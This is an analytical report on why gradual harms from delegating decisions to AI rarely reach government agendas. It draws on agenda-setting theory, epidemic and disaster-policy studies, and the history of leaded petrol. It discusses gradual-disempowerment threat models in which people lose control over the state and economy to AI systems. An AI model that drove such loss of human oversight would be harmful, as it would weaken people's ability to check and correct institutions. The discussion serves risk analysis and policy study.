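# Policy windows for gradual AI risks that lack a focusing event

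## Gradual harms from handing decisions to AI, and how problems reach a government's agenda

Gradual AI risks are harms that build up over years as organisations delegate more decisions to AI systems, letting them make, or in practice settle, decisions that people used to make. Governments often change the rules for a technology after a disaster, but many of these harms may never produce one. Whether they can get a government's attention in some other way is a question about both AI and politics. Political science has theories of how officials come to notice some problems and leave others alone.

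Imagine a benefits agency that buys a system to read each claim and recommend paying or refusing it. In the first year, caseworkers check every recommendation against the file and overturn one in twenty. The system improves, so by the third year they overturn one in two hundred, and managers reasonably give each caseworker more claims. Caseworkers start to read only the summary and click "approve". The older staff retire. The agency stops running the course that taught recruits to decide a claim from the file, because nobody does that any more. In the tenth year, a minister asks whether the rules treat seasonal workers fairly, and nobody at the agency can answer without asking the system. There was no particular day on which any of this hurt anyone, and most claimants got their money sooner. But the agency can no longer check its own decisions, and it can't easily go back to making them itself.

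### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what might happen if people handed decisions to AI everywhere. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps of delegation, with no sudden takeover. Most earlier work on catastrophic AI risk dealt with people misusing AI or a system seizing control. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either, even if every AI system did just what its owner asked.

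Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states today broadly give people what they want. First, people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, the systems cannot run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people fed, educated and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second, implicit influence may be the more important one, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

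The state is the clearest case. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to care about their schooling and productivity. It also needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse orders, and officials, who use their own judgement when applying rules to people. If AI companies' profits replace wages as the tax base, and machines take over policing and paperwork, the government has less reason to care about its citizens, even while elections go on as before. The paper's nearest real example is the rentier state, which draws its income from oil or a similar source and so depends less on its citizens. The comparison is suggestive, though oil states differ from other states in many ways besides their revenue.

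In the economy, people earn by working and influence what is produced through their spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. AI that replaces workers would reduce both kinds of influence at once. Competition encourages this, because a company that keeps close human oversight may lose to one that gives it up. In what the paper calls anticipatory disinvestment, people who expect a machine to take over a task stop paying to learn it, and the resulting lack of skilled people makes the machine necessary. The agency that closed its training course did this. Culture, the third system, has so far needed people to carry it, so beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, select and pass on material would make culture less dependent on people and weaken that limit on harmful beliefs.

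Kulveit and colleagues say that using one of the three systems to keep another in check only moves the burden. A state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, for example, but they argue that citizens who live on government payments have less influence over the government than citizens whose taxes it needs.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to secure even food and shelter, and in the paper's view this could end in human extinction. The relative form is harder for politics to address because the economy grows and public services improve while it happens. It can be taken seriously without accepting the claims about the absolute form, which are much more speculative.

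The 2026 critique *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence step by step. If the critique is right, anything that interrupts the process matters a good deal, including a crisis that gives governments a reason to step in.

### The "normal technology" reply

The best-known opposing view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its large effects to take decades because a new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange themselves around it, and each stage can only happen so fast. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central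 power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits are tightest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most still used simple, decades-old methods. A more complex tool, which the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, did well in the company's own tests but then missed two thirds of cases on the wards. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. AI systems have become far more capable in the more than two years since that survey. However, in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that effects will arrive slowly even if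 capabilities advance fast, and that harm arises when someone deploys a system, which gives firms, professions and regulators many places to intervene.

They are fairly optimistic about delegation itself. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, through audits, monitoring and devices that halt a system when it passes a safety threshold. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person either becomes a "rubber stamp" or makes the organisation too slow to compete. They expect organisations to limit how much control they give up, since badly controlled AI makes too many costly errors to be good business. Regulators can correct problems that the market does not, as they did with new curbs on automated trading after the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices.

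Both camps expect gradual change, but they disagree about whether its being gradual helps. Slow diffusion gives a government time to adapt but no reason to begin. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay relies on errors to prompt correction. Something goes wrong, it costs somebody money, and a firm or a regulator tightens up. The imaginary agency had hardly any such errors, and the previous year's results justified each reduction in checking. The flash crash is also an awkward example, since it was a sudden event with a date and a visible loss.

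Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly conceded this point. Their remedy for AI risk is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and adapt to it, and they admit in the AI as Normal Technology guide that they should have said more clearly that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US federal government does badly. The government has to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and build early warning systems, and they call its record so far underwhelming. That essay is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which involve deliberate attackers, and the government is unlikely to handle harms without an attacker any better.

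They also share some views with their strongest opponents, the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress towards superintelligence. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and three members of that team agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems, including government decision making. They also agree that the normal-technology view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do is in use within a decade. The first agreement is less helpful than it seems, because the benefits agency never gave its software autonomous control and a caseworker approved every decision.

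### Why these harms rarely make news

In a 2019 article for Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe pointed out that analysts had sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents, and that some risks fit neither category. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) builds on their work and describes systemic harms, which come from the actions of many people rather than from a single acute event. Such harms give journalists very little to report, because a loss of skill across a thousand offices can't be dated to a particular month, unlike the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

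The loss is also thinly spread. A claimant who cannot find a human being to reconsider her case loses an afternoon, and she has no easy way of meeting others in the same position. There is also no obvious culprit. The agency's position came from a software purchase, a caseload target, some retirements and a cancelled course, and the people responsible could defend each of them. Bales adds that AI harms may interact and do more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. If so, it is even harder to work out how much of the damage any one decision caused.

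The benefits of handing decisions to AI come early and go to the people who make that choice. A manager, for example, sees shorter queues within the budget year. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services, so anyone who warns of the risks has to argue against visible improvements. Even a disaster might not lead to useful action, because the attention it drew could come too late. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has proposed that small AI harms could wear down a society's resilience until some triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

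*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a more radical explanation. People usually explain policy myopia as misplaced attention, in which officials deal with conspicuous minor matters and neglect important ones that few people notice. The paper treats it as a cause of disempowerment in its own right. It argues that once AI systems allocate resources according to what is conspicuous, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, and institutions cut it. This causal story is set around 2049, and there is no evidence yet that it will happen. A milder form has already occurred at the agency, where a higher caseload target left nobody with time to ask what the staff were forgetting.

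### How a problem gets onto the agenda

The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. If a legislature spends the spring on a failed bank and a flood, any problems at the benefits agency are not on its agenda.

Much of the vocabulary for explaining how problems reach a government's agenda comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied how health and transport problems reached federal officials. His 1984 theory, multiple streams, grew out of earlier work on organisations. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), that work described organisations in which problems, solutions, participants and chances to decide often exist independently and combine in unpredictable ways. Kingdon reduced these to three streams. The problem stream holds conditions that officials have come to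 see as needing action, for example after an auditor reports that caseworkers now overturn almost none of an AI system's decisions. The policy stream holds worked-out proposals, such as a draft rule that staff must decide one claim in fifty without the system. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups. For example, a new minister might take office having promised voters that a person would decide their claims.

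The draft rule can go unused for ten years while the other two streams develop separately. A policy window is a limited period when a proposal has an unusually good chance of being adopted, such as the three months when the agency's software contract is up for renewal. Accounts differ slightly on the order. In Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, the streams unite and then the window opens. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who survey research on the theory, treat the window as a brief opportunity to join the streams. Their version leaves more work for the policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time and reputation in joining a solution to a problem when a window opens. An example would be a retired caseworker who has taken the same draft rule to four ministers in a row.

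Problems can come to officials' attention through focusing events or indicators. In 1997, Thomas Birkland narrowed Kingdon's looser idea of a focusing event to a sudden, rare and harmful event that officials and the public learn of at nearly the same time. For example, if the agency's system stopped forty thousand payments overnight, the minister and the claimants would hear about it on the same morning news. An indicator is a regularly measured number that shows how large a problem is and whether it is growing, such as the share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn each quarter. Kingdon thought that indicators often don't draw attention to a problem without an event, a symbol or an official's own experience.

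For delegation to AI, the difficulty begins earlier, with finding a meaningful indicator. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, AI's share of GDP separate from labour and capital, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. They acknowledge that there is often no outside reference point for such measures. The agency's overturn rate has the same weakness, because it falls both when the system improves and when staff stop checking its decisions. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window*, analysed 63 US federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and found minimal attention to focusing events or to indicators of social and ethical concerns.

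The second theory, punctuated equilibrium, comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They hold that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in large jumps, because officials can follow only a few issues at once and leave the rest alone. Researchers have since measured this pattern in government budgets. Two of their ideas matter for slow harms. The first is the policy image, which is how people commonly understand an issue. People could come to see the agency's software as a machine that nobody can question rather than a tool that cuts queues, even if its code stayed the same. The second is the venue, a body with authority to act on the issue. Venue shifting means taking the issue to a different body, as a claimant would if parliament ignored her and she asked a court whether an official had really decided her case.

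Governments also differ in what they do next. An anticipatory law is one passed before the harm it addresses has become widespread. A rule in the agency's second year requiring it to keep training people to decide claims by hand would have been an example. After a failure, compensating the people who lost money or repairing the product is cheaper than structural reform, which changes who may decide, who is answerable for the decision and what human capacity an organisation must keep.

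Some people who work on policy doubt that much of this happens outside a crisis. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a forum post based on conversations about policymaking in Washington, claims that most change beyond what people already consider acceptable comes from advocates who exploit a crisis skilfully. This is a practitioner's impression, not based on a count of cases. If it holds for delegation to AI, the benefits agency will get attention only after something goes badly wrong, when it may have no staff left who could do the work. The open questions are whether harms of this kind can reach the policy agenda without a crisis, and which public failures of AI systems could lead to structural reform rather than compensation or a software patch.

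## How attention shifts without a disaster

### Two definitions of a focusing event

Whether a slow harm can reach the policy agenda without a crisis depends partly on what counts as a crisis. Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", applied it to powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as well as disasters. If a minister's mother lost her benefit and nobody at the agency could tell her why, Kingdon's definition would count this as a focusing event for the minister, even if no newspaper reported it.

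Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires, among other things, that its harm or threat of harm be concentrated on a definable place or community. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, proposes dropping symbols and personal experience from the concept because neither happens at an identifiable time and place. Kingdon's example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, an expensive hospital machine that came to stand for the rising cost of American medicine. No single day's events gave it that meaning. People already had a vague sense that costs were out of hand, and the scanner gave them a concrete example.

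By Kingdon's count, almost every problem that reaches the agenda has had a focusing event of some kind, so the claim that nothing changes without one is close to true by definition. By Birkland's count, medical costs got there without one. His version is more useful for slow harms because it leaves something to find out. (Writers on AI safety also speak of "warning shots", for which they have proposed criteria of their own.)

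Civilian nuclear power in the United States is an example of attention shifting before a disaster. According to *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), the government promoted it after the war as cheap and clean, and a small circle of officials, companies and congressional committees ran it with little outside interest. From the late 1960s, local activists, environmentalists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at licensing hearings, and then in Congress and the courts. During the 1970s, critical newspaper articles began to outnumber favourable ones. Baumgartner and Jones concluded that by 1974 the old circle had collapsed and civilian nuclear power was effectively dead. The Three Mile Island accident, which many people believe killed the industry, happened five years later.

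The policy image of a technology can therefore change without a disaster. But campaigners against nuclear power could describe a meltdown that their listeners could picture, long before anybody had seen one at an American plant. It is much harder to frighten people with a gradual loss of skill, such as office staff forgetting how to decide claims.

Disasters also do less than people expect. Birkland once thought that an event clarified the causes of a problem and so narrowed the argument about solutions, but in the 2019 paper he calls that view incomplete at best. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly passed the Patriot Act, much of which the political right had wanted for years. The official commission on the attacks didn't report until 2004. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, people blamed guns, video games and lax parents, among other things, and Congress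 settled on harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it could easily enact. Both responses depended a good deal on what was already drafted or easy to do.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it examined changed the dominant issues in their field, but that the effects varied with the event and with the groups already active there. Brookings concludes that an event does not automatically open a policy window, and that it helps to have organised groups ready to act. People who claim benefits are rarely organised in that way.

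### Windows that open on a date

Kingdon noticed that some policy windows open on schedule, for instance when a law comes up for renewal. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted windows into four types. Routine windows follow a fixed procedure such as the annual budget. Discretionary windows open because a politician chooses to take up an issue. Spillover windows open for an issue because a related one already has attention, and random windows follow accidents and crises.

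To see how common each type was, Howlett counted monthly mentions of six issues in the Canadian Parliament from 1977 to 1992: Native affairs, the constitution, drug abuse, capital punishment, acid rain and nuclear power. Mentions of all six followed cycles, such as a yearly and a half-yearly one for acid rain, rather than the irregular pattern expected if random events drove attention. Howlett found no evidence of random windows. The test is fairly weak, because Parliament meets and breaks on a regular calendar, which could produce cycles in mentions of almost any issue.

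More direct evidence comes from particular dates. Mentions of all six issues rose with the speech from the throne, in which a Canadian government sets out its programme, and mentions of five rose with the budget. Total mentions were also high in the run-up to elections and just after them. These links are real but small, and the correlations with throne speeches and budgets never exceed 0.24. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The largest correlation, 0.52, came from spillover between Native affairs and the constitution. Newspaper coverage clearly led Parliament on only one issue, capital punishment, by two months.

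Members of Parliament can also mention a problem without passing a law about it. Howlett's data cover only the agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal come together. Later versions of Kingdon's theory, described by Brookings, separate this from the decision window, in which somebody still has to assemble the votes.

Scheduled windows still suit slow harms better than any other kind of window, because they open without anyone having to be hurt. Suppose the law that let the benefits agency buy its software had required a public review every five years. A policy entrepreneur would know the date well ahead and could use the time to test whether caseworkers can still decide a claim unaided. But everyone else with a grievance would know the date too, and someone must have cared enough at the start to write the review into the law.

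### Why officials react late and then all at once

Punctuated equilibrium theory explains more generally why attention comes in bursts. Political scientists call the difficulty of getting an institution to change course "friction". Officials have to notice a problem, agree about it and find the votes or the money. While their attention is elsewhere, the gap between a problem and the policy for dealing with it can widen for years without any response. Once pressure passes a threshold, attention builds because each committee or newspaper that takes up the issue gives others a reason to follow. Officials who had paid the problem little attention become hypersensitive to it and may do more than the gap requires.

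In an invented example, harm grows by 2 points a year from zero, and the government acts in year 10, when the harm it perceives reaches 20. If the policy image halves the harm it perceives, perhaps because everyone thinks of the software as a tool for cutting queues, the government acts in year 20, when the real harm is 40. If the harm instead starts at 2 points in year 1 and doubles every year, the same halving delays action by only one year, from year 5 to year 6, but the real harm grows from 32 to 64 in that year.

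| How harm grows | What officials perceive | Year of action | Real harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | All of it | 10 | 20 |
| 2 points a year | Half of it | 20 | 40 |
| Doubles each year | All of it | 5 | 32 |
| Doubles each year | Half of it | 6 | 64 |

When harm grows steadily, the misleading image delays action by ten years. When harm doubles each year, the delay is only one year, but the real harm when the government acts is still twice as large as it would have been with an accurate image. If the agency loses its last competent trainers when harm reaches 30, a government that sees steadily growing harm accurately acts in time, but one that sees only half of it acts too late. If the harm doubles each year, even a government that sees it accurately acts too late, because the harm jumps from 16 to 32 in a single year.

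Delegation to AI may be worse than any case in the table, because people can lose the ability to notice the harm as they lose the skill. Suppose officials perceive all of a steadily growing harm at first, but the share they perceive falls by 5 percentage points a year as experienced staff leave. The perceived harm then peaks at 10 points in year 10, which is below the threshold, so the government never acts. By year 20, officials perceive none of the harm, although it has reached 40 points.

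Friction affects the statistical distribution of policy changes. Suppose a government makes no change for nine years and then a change of 20 points in the tenth. Nine of its yearly changes are close to the average of 2, and one is far from it. Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives rare extremes much more weight. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, and a government that adjusted a little every year, with ordinary variation, would stay near that value. The ten-year pattern has a kurtosis of about 8, and a single 40-point change in twenty years would raise it to about 18.

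Baumgartner and Jones looked for this shape in the yearly changes to US federal budgets between 1947 and 2003 in each programme area. A normal distribution would produce about 15 to 20 extreme cases among the roughly 3,300 values. They found 75 increases of more than 160%, before counting any extreme cuts, and a tall central peak of very small changes. Researchers have since found the same basic shape in the budgets of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. It is more pronounced in budgets than in legislative hearings, since a committee can take up a new subject much more easily than a government can move money. Hearings about AI are therefore weak evidence that further government action will follow.

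The shape of the distribution fits the friction model but doesn't prove it. Wars and recessions also make spending jump, so even a government that responded to each promptly and in proportion would produce some extreme values. The case for friction also rests on histories, such as that of nuclear power, in which researchers can see that a problem went unattended while evidence accumulated.

### Attention to epidemics in Congress and the press

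Disease outbreaks lie between sudden disasters and slow harms, and their case counts allow a more direct look at how indicators affect attention. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted how often the New York Times and the Congressional Record, which reports floor debate in Congress, mentioned COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, avian flu or swine flu over the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. They estimated how those mentions varied with the number of human cases worldwide.

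A rise of one standard deviation in SARS cases, about 685 people, was associated with 16% more entries in the Congressional Record and 32% more stories in the New York Times. The Congress result is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. For COVID-19, a rise of about 1.7 million cases was associated with almost 70% more entries and over 300% more stories. The paper probably understates the COVID-19 effects because it treats its coefficients as percentage changes. Count models of the kind it uses normally work in logarithms, so the coefficients would mean roughly twice as many entries and thirty times as many stories.

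The avian flu result is the most interesting one for slow harms. An increase of only eight human cases was associated with 32% more entries in the Congressional Record. Legislators were evidently responding to what the virus might do if it spread between people.

COVID-19 mostly fails Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though commentators routinely called it one. It was rare and harmful, but it took weeks to reach the United States, it struck everywhere, and officials knew of it before most of the public did. It still dominated the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and that an indicator that climbs fast enough works much like a focusing event. They sort cases by how quickly the indicators build up and how long the episode lasts.

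| | Lasts weeks or a couple of months | Lasts many months or longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicators build slowly** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in Washington | Avian flu: time to prepare |
| **Indicators build fast** | SARS in 2003 and most natural disasters: a burst of attention that soon fades | COVID-19: several policy windows, used mainly for relief |

COVID-19, the fast, long-lasting case, drew the most attention but, at least at first, not the most foresight. Congress enacted eleven COVID-19 laws between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion economic relief package, but none aimed to prevent the next pandemic. The study went to press in early 2021, too soon to judge what came later. By contrast, the slow threat of avian flu led policymakers to revisit, before any pandemic, how the government organises for health emergencies and who is liable for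 harm from vaccines. These were preparations rather than deep reforms.

Delegation to AI falls into the same slow, long-lasting category as avian flu, which is mildly encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect. The World Health Organization publishes counts of avian flu cases, whereas nobody counts the offices that can no longer check their own decisions. Legislators also already knew what a flu pandemic was. Finally, DeLeo and colleagues call an episode "long" if it lasts from several months to more than a year, while the hypothetical benefits agency took ten years to lose its skills.

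Sudden events may draw less public attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that public attention fell significantly during the pandemic and stayed lower afterwards. The paper attributes this to information overload, misinformation and political polarisation. Eighteen storms is a small sample, and hurricanes differ in strength and in where they land. But if the finding holds up, waiting for a disaster to draw attention to a risk is a worse strategy than it was before the pandemic.

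### Whether voters reward prevention

Even an official who sees a slow harm clearly may have little reason to act on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US government spending on natural disasters with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though, by the paper's estimate, a dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15 in future damage. This gives politicians more reason to fund relief than preparedness. Similarly, a minister responsible for the benefits agency might get credit for compensating wrongly refused claimants but none for having kept the training course open.

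Later research disputes the idea that voters prefer relief to preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) points out that Healy and Malhotra inferred preferences from votes rather than asking people what they wanted. In a 2023 study that did ask, the median respondent divided $100 million almost evenly, with 52% for relief and 48% for preparedness, a far larger share for preparedness than the United States spends. The Georgia Tech researchers also looked at referendums on disaster-related issues to check whether people's votes matched their stated preferences, and report that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study with a similar result, and adds that legislators typically believe the opposite.

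The two sets of findings are compatible. People may favour prevention when asked about it in a survey or ballot, yet fail to notice at a general election that a levee held, because relief brings media coverage and payments while successful prevention leaves nothing to see. Politicians who look mainly at election results would then underestimate public support for prevention.

The most relevant result for harms without a disaster is probably in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), an account of research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino. They found that people who oppose preparedness spending do so because they lack information about its advantages or misunderstand them, not because they have never been through a disaster. That suggests explaining the advantages can build some of the support that people usually expect a catastrophe to build. But all of this research concerns hazards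 that voters already recognise, such as floods and epidemics. Someone asking for money to keep caseworkers in practice would first have to persuade voters that there is a hazard.

### What US officials noticed about AI

Early government documents on AI give some idea of which signals policymakers noticed. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded the 63 federal AI strategy documents paragraph by paragraph. He defined focusing events more broadly than Birkland, including technical breakthroughs, moves by rival countries and AI victories at games as well as scandals and protests. Nearly 96% of the events the documents mentioned, and 84% of the indicators, were economic, geopolitical or technical. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. The press had by then reported wrongful arrests, biased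 hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but the documents mention very few of these incidents.

Fifty-seven of the 63 documents discuss ethics, but innovation is the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in 12. Ethical concerns often appear as obstacles to adoption. The Commerce Department, for example, worried that suspicions of bias "may slow societal acceptance and adoption of the technology". The most common problem in the documents is the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. Schiff lists the 16 problems that came up often enough to include, and the loss of people able to do a job without AI is not among them. The closest, workforce and education, is largely about a shortage of technical workers.

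In the friction model, this is a policy image that filters the signal. A government that sees slow adoption as the problem will read a falling rate of human corrections as good news. Brookings describes later work by Schiff that found a similar pattern in Congress, where legislators' attention to AI followed public attention on social media when the discussion was about economics, but not when it was about ethics.

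The study is limited because Schiff did all the coding himself and most of the documents come from the executive branch. The documents also end in 2020, before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation, so they reveal little about how officials see AI now. But they do show that reported failures can have almost no effect on official documents when they don't fit the prevailing image.

### Crisis attention as a cause of the problem

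Crisis-driven attention arrives late. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Subramanyam Sahoo) argues that it also does damage while it lasts, because each crisis pulls analysts and money out of prevention and they don't come back. An institution that is always responding to emergencies loses the people who could question an AI system's recommendations, so it delegates more to the system and then has even less use for such people.

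Sahoo turns the argument into a simulation. Its main equation gives an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions, C, from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, from 0 to 1, and it rises as crises become more conspicuous and as capacity falls. An institution that delegates every decision and leaves its capacity unused loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. In the baseline run, capacity drops below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Changing the two rates shifts this to between 8 and 50 years. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions delay it to about 25 years, and a budget for prevention work that can't be diverted to emergencies delays it to about 38.

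The paper presents as robust its finding that a point of no return appears whatever rates one chooses. This follows directly from the equation, because nothing on the right-hand side can make C grow. In the model, retraining, new recruits and reopened courses therefore have no effect, and any institution that delegates anything at all must decline. Sahoo reports that his most ambitious reform package restores capacity, but the equation as printed can't produce a recovery, so that result must rest on a further assumption.

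The model's inputs are also doubtful. Some of the rates come from studies of individual memory and skill, which may have little bearing on a government department, and one of the works Sahoo cites for rapid skill loss is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. He checks the model against real data using a fall in US federal spending on prevention from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, which he describes as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That cannot be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is between 5 and 6% of that.

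The simulation therefore can't be used to estimate how long a government has or to determine whether the loss is irreversible. But its feedback loop is clear enough to test. If delegation reduces skill, and a lack of skill leads to more delegation, the decline speeds up. The claim that crises start the loop needs separate evidence, and there is some reason to doubt it because concern about a future avian flu emergency led to preparation. A direct test would be to track the analysts whom governments moved to emergency work in 2008 or 2020 and count how many returned to their old jobs. Sahoo lists how long experts stay in prevention roles as one of his indicators, but he has not yet collected the figures.

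## Leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance

The contrast between leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance suggests that an indicator is not enough to get a slow harm dealt with. Lead from car exhausts and drug-resistant bacteria both harmed people for decades, and scientists measured both harms. The United States has almost entirely eliminated lead from car exhausts, but deaths from drug-resistant bacteria are still expected to rise.

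### The refinery poisonings of 1924

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that stops petrol from burning unevenly in an engine, a fault called knock. American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in February 1923. Four months earlier, a chemistry professor, William Mansfield Clark, had warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health".

In October 1924, workers making leaded petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, went violently insane. Five or seven of them died, depending on the account, and at least twelve men died at two other plants. This was a focusing event by Birkland's strict definition, and at first it had the effect of one. *'Gift of God'* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reports that sales and production stopped at various times during the 1920s. A conference in Washington in May 1925 asked for an expert committee on the danger to the public.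 *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926) followed in January. The Public Health Service concluded that the diluted additive posed no immediate threat. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead.

Industry pressure explains part of this. Rosner and Markowitz describe officials and scientists under pressure to play down the hazard, and *Ethyl lead gas history*, an online history of the additive, reports that executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to it. But the event also drew attention to the wrong harm. The dead men had worked with the additive, which suggested that factories should handle it more carefully. A child living beside a busy road would take in tiny amounts for years, and a committee with less than eight months to report had little chance of detecting the effects.

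### A rule that came before most of the proof

For the next forty years, the lead industry paid for most of the research on lead and health, and most of the published studies favoured the industry, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009). Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal health rule on leaded petrol.

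One of the first serious challenges came in 1965 from a geochemist, Clair Patterson. He compared the lead in Americans' bodies with his estimate of what people would absorb in an unpolluted world, and concluded that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount. Doctors had tended to treat the typical level as normal because almost everybody had it.

No federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from hazards of this kind until 1970, when Congress passed the Clean Air Act and the government created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To meet the new limits on carbon monoxide and smog, carmakers chose the catalytic converter, an exhaust device that lead disables. Cars with converters needed petrol with at most 0.05 grams of lead a gallon, while leaded petrol could contain up to 4 grams, so the EPA required filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974.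 The requirement was meant to protect the converters and benefited children only incidentally. In Howlett's terms this was a spillover window, because existing attention to smog led to action on lead.

Industry representatives then argued that a separate health rule was unnecessary, since leaded petrol would disappear as drivers scrapped their old cars. Bridbord and Hanson still wanted the rule, to speed up the phase-out and to guard against a new engine that could meet the smog limits while burning leaded fuel. Both were in their first full-time jobs, and they had the assignment mainly because nobody else was free.

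The EPA proposed a limit in February 1972. Witnesses at the hearings warned that it would endanger as many as 50 refineries, and one small, old refinery did close, purportedly because of the lead rules. A lobbyist offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 caused queues at the pumps, and senior executives told the two men that removing lead was politically impossible because refiners would need more oil to make up for it. This crisis in another field could easily have stopped the rule, but a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, kept it alive. On 28 October 1973 a federal appeals court gave the EPA 30 days to decide, and on 6 December the agency issued a rule meant to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% by 1980.

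That was 51 years after Clark's letter, eight years after Patterson's paper, and six years before the best-known study of what lead does to children who don't seem ill. Herbert Needleman and colleagues (1979) collected baby teeth, which store lead, from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. The 58 children with high lead levels in their teeth scored about four and a half points lower on IQ tests than the 100 with low levels. Critics argued for years about whether the study had properly allowed for differences between the families. The EPA had already acted by then, reading the Clean Air Act as allowing precautions without irrefutable evidence of harm.

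### Blood tests and the cost-benefit analysis of 1985

The decisive figure came from the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which had a much broader purpose than measuring lead. The survey collected blood from a large representative sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980, just as the petrol rules were taking effect. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in 1983 that average blood lead had fallen by about 37% over those years.

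In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues at the EPA examined the link between lead in petrol and lead in blood. Blood lead fell over the years as petrol lead fell, but it rose each summer, when people drove more. A general improvement in diet or housing wouldn't easily produce that pattern. The link held after the team allowed for income, nutrition and other sources of lead. Petrol accounted for about half the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. Experimenters who changed the isotopes in petrol lead to trace it in blood reached similar conclusions.

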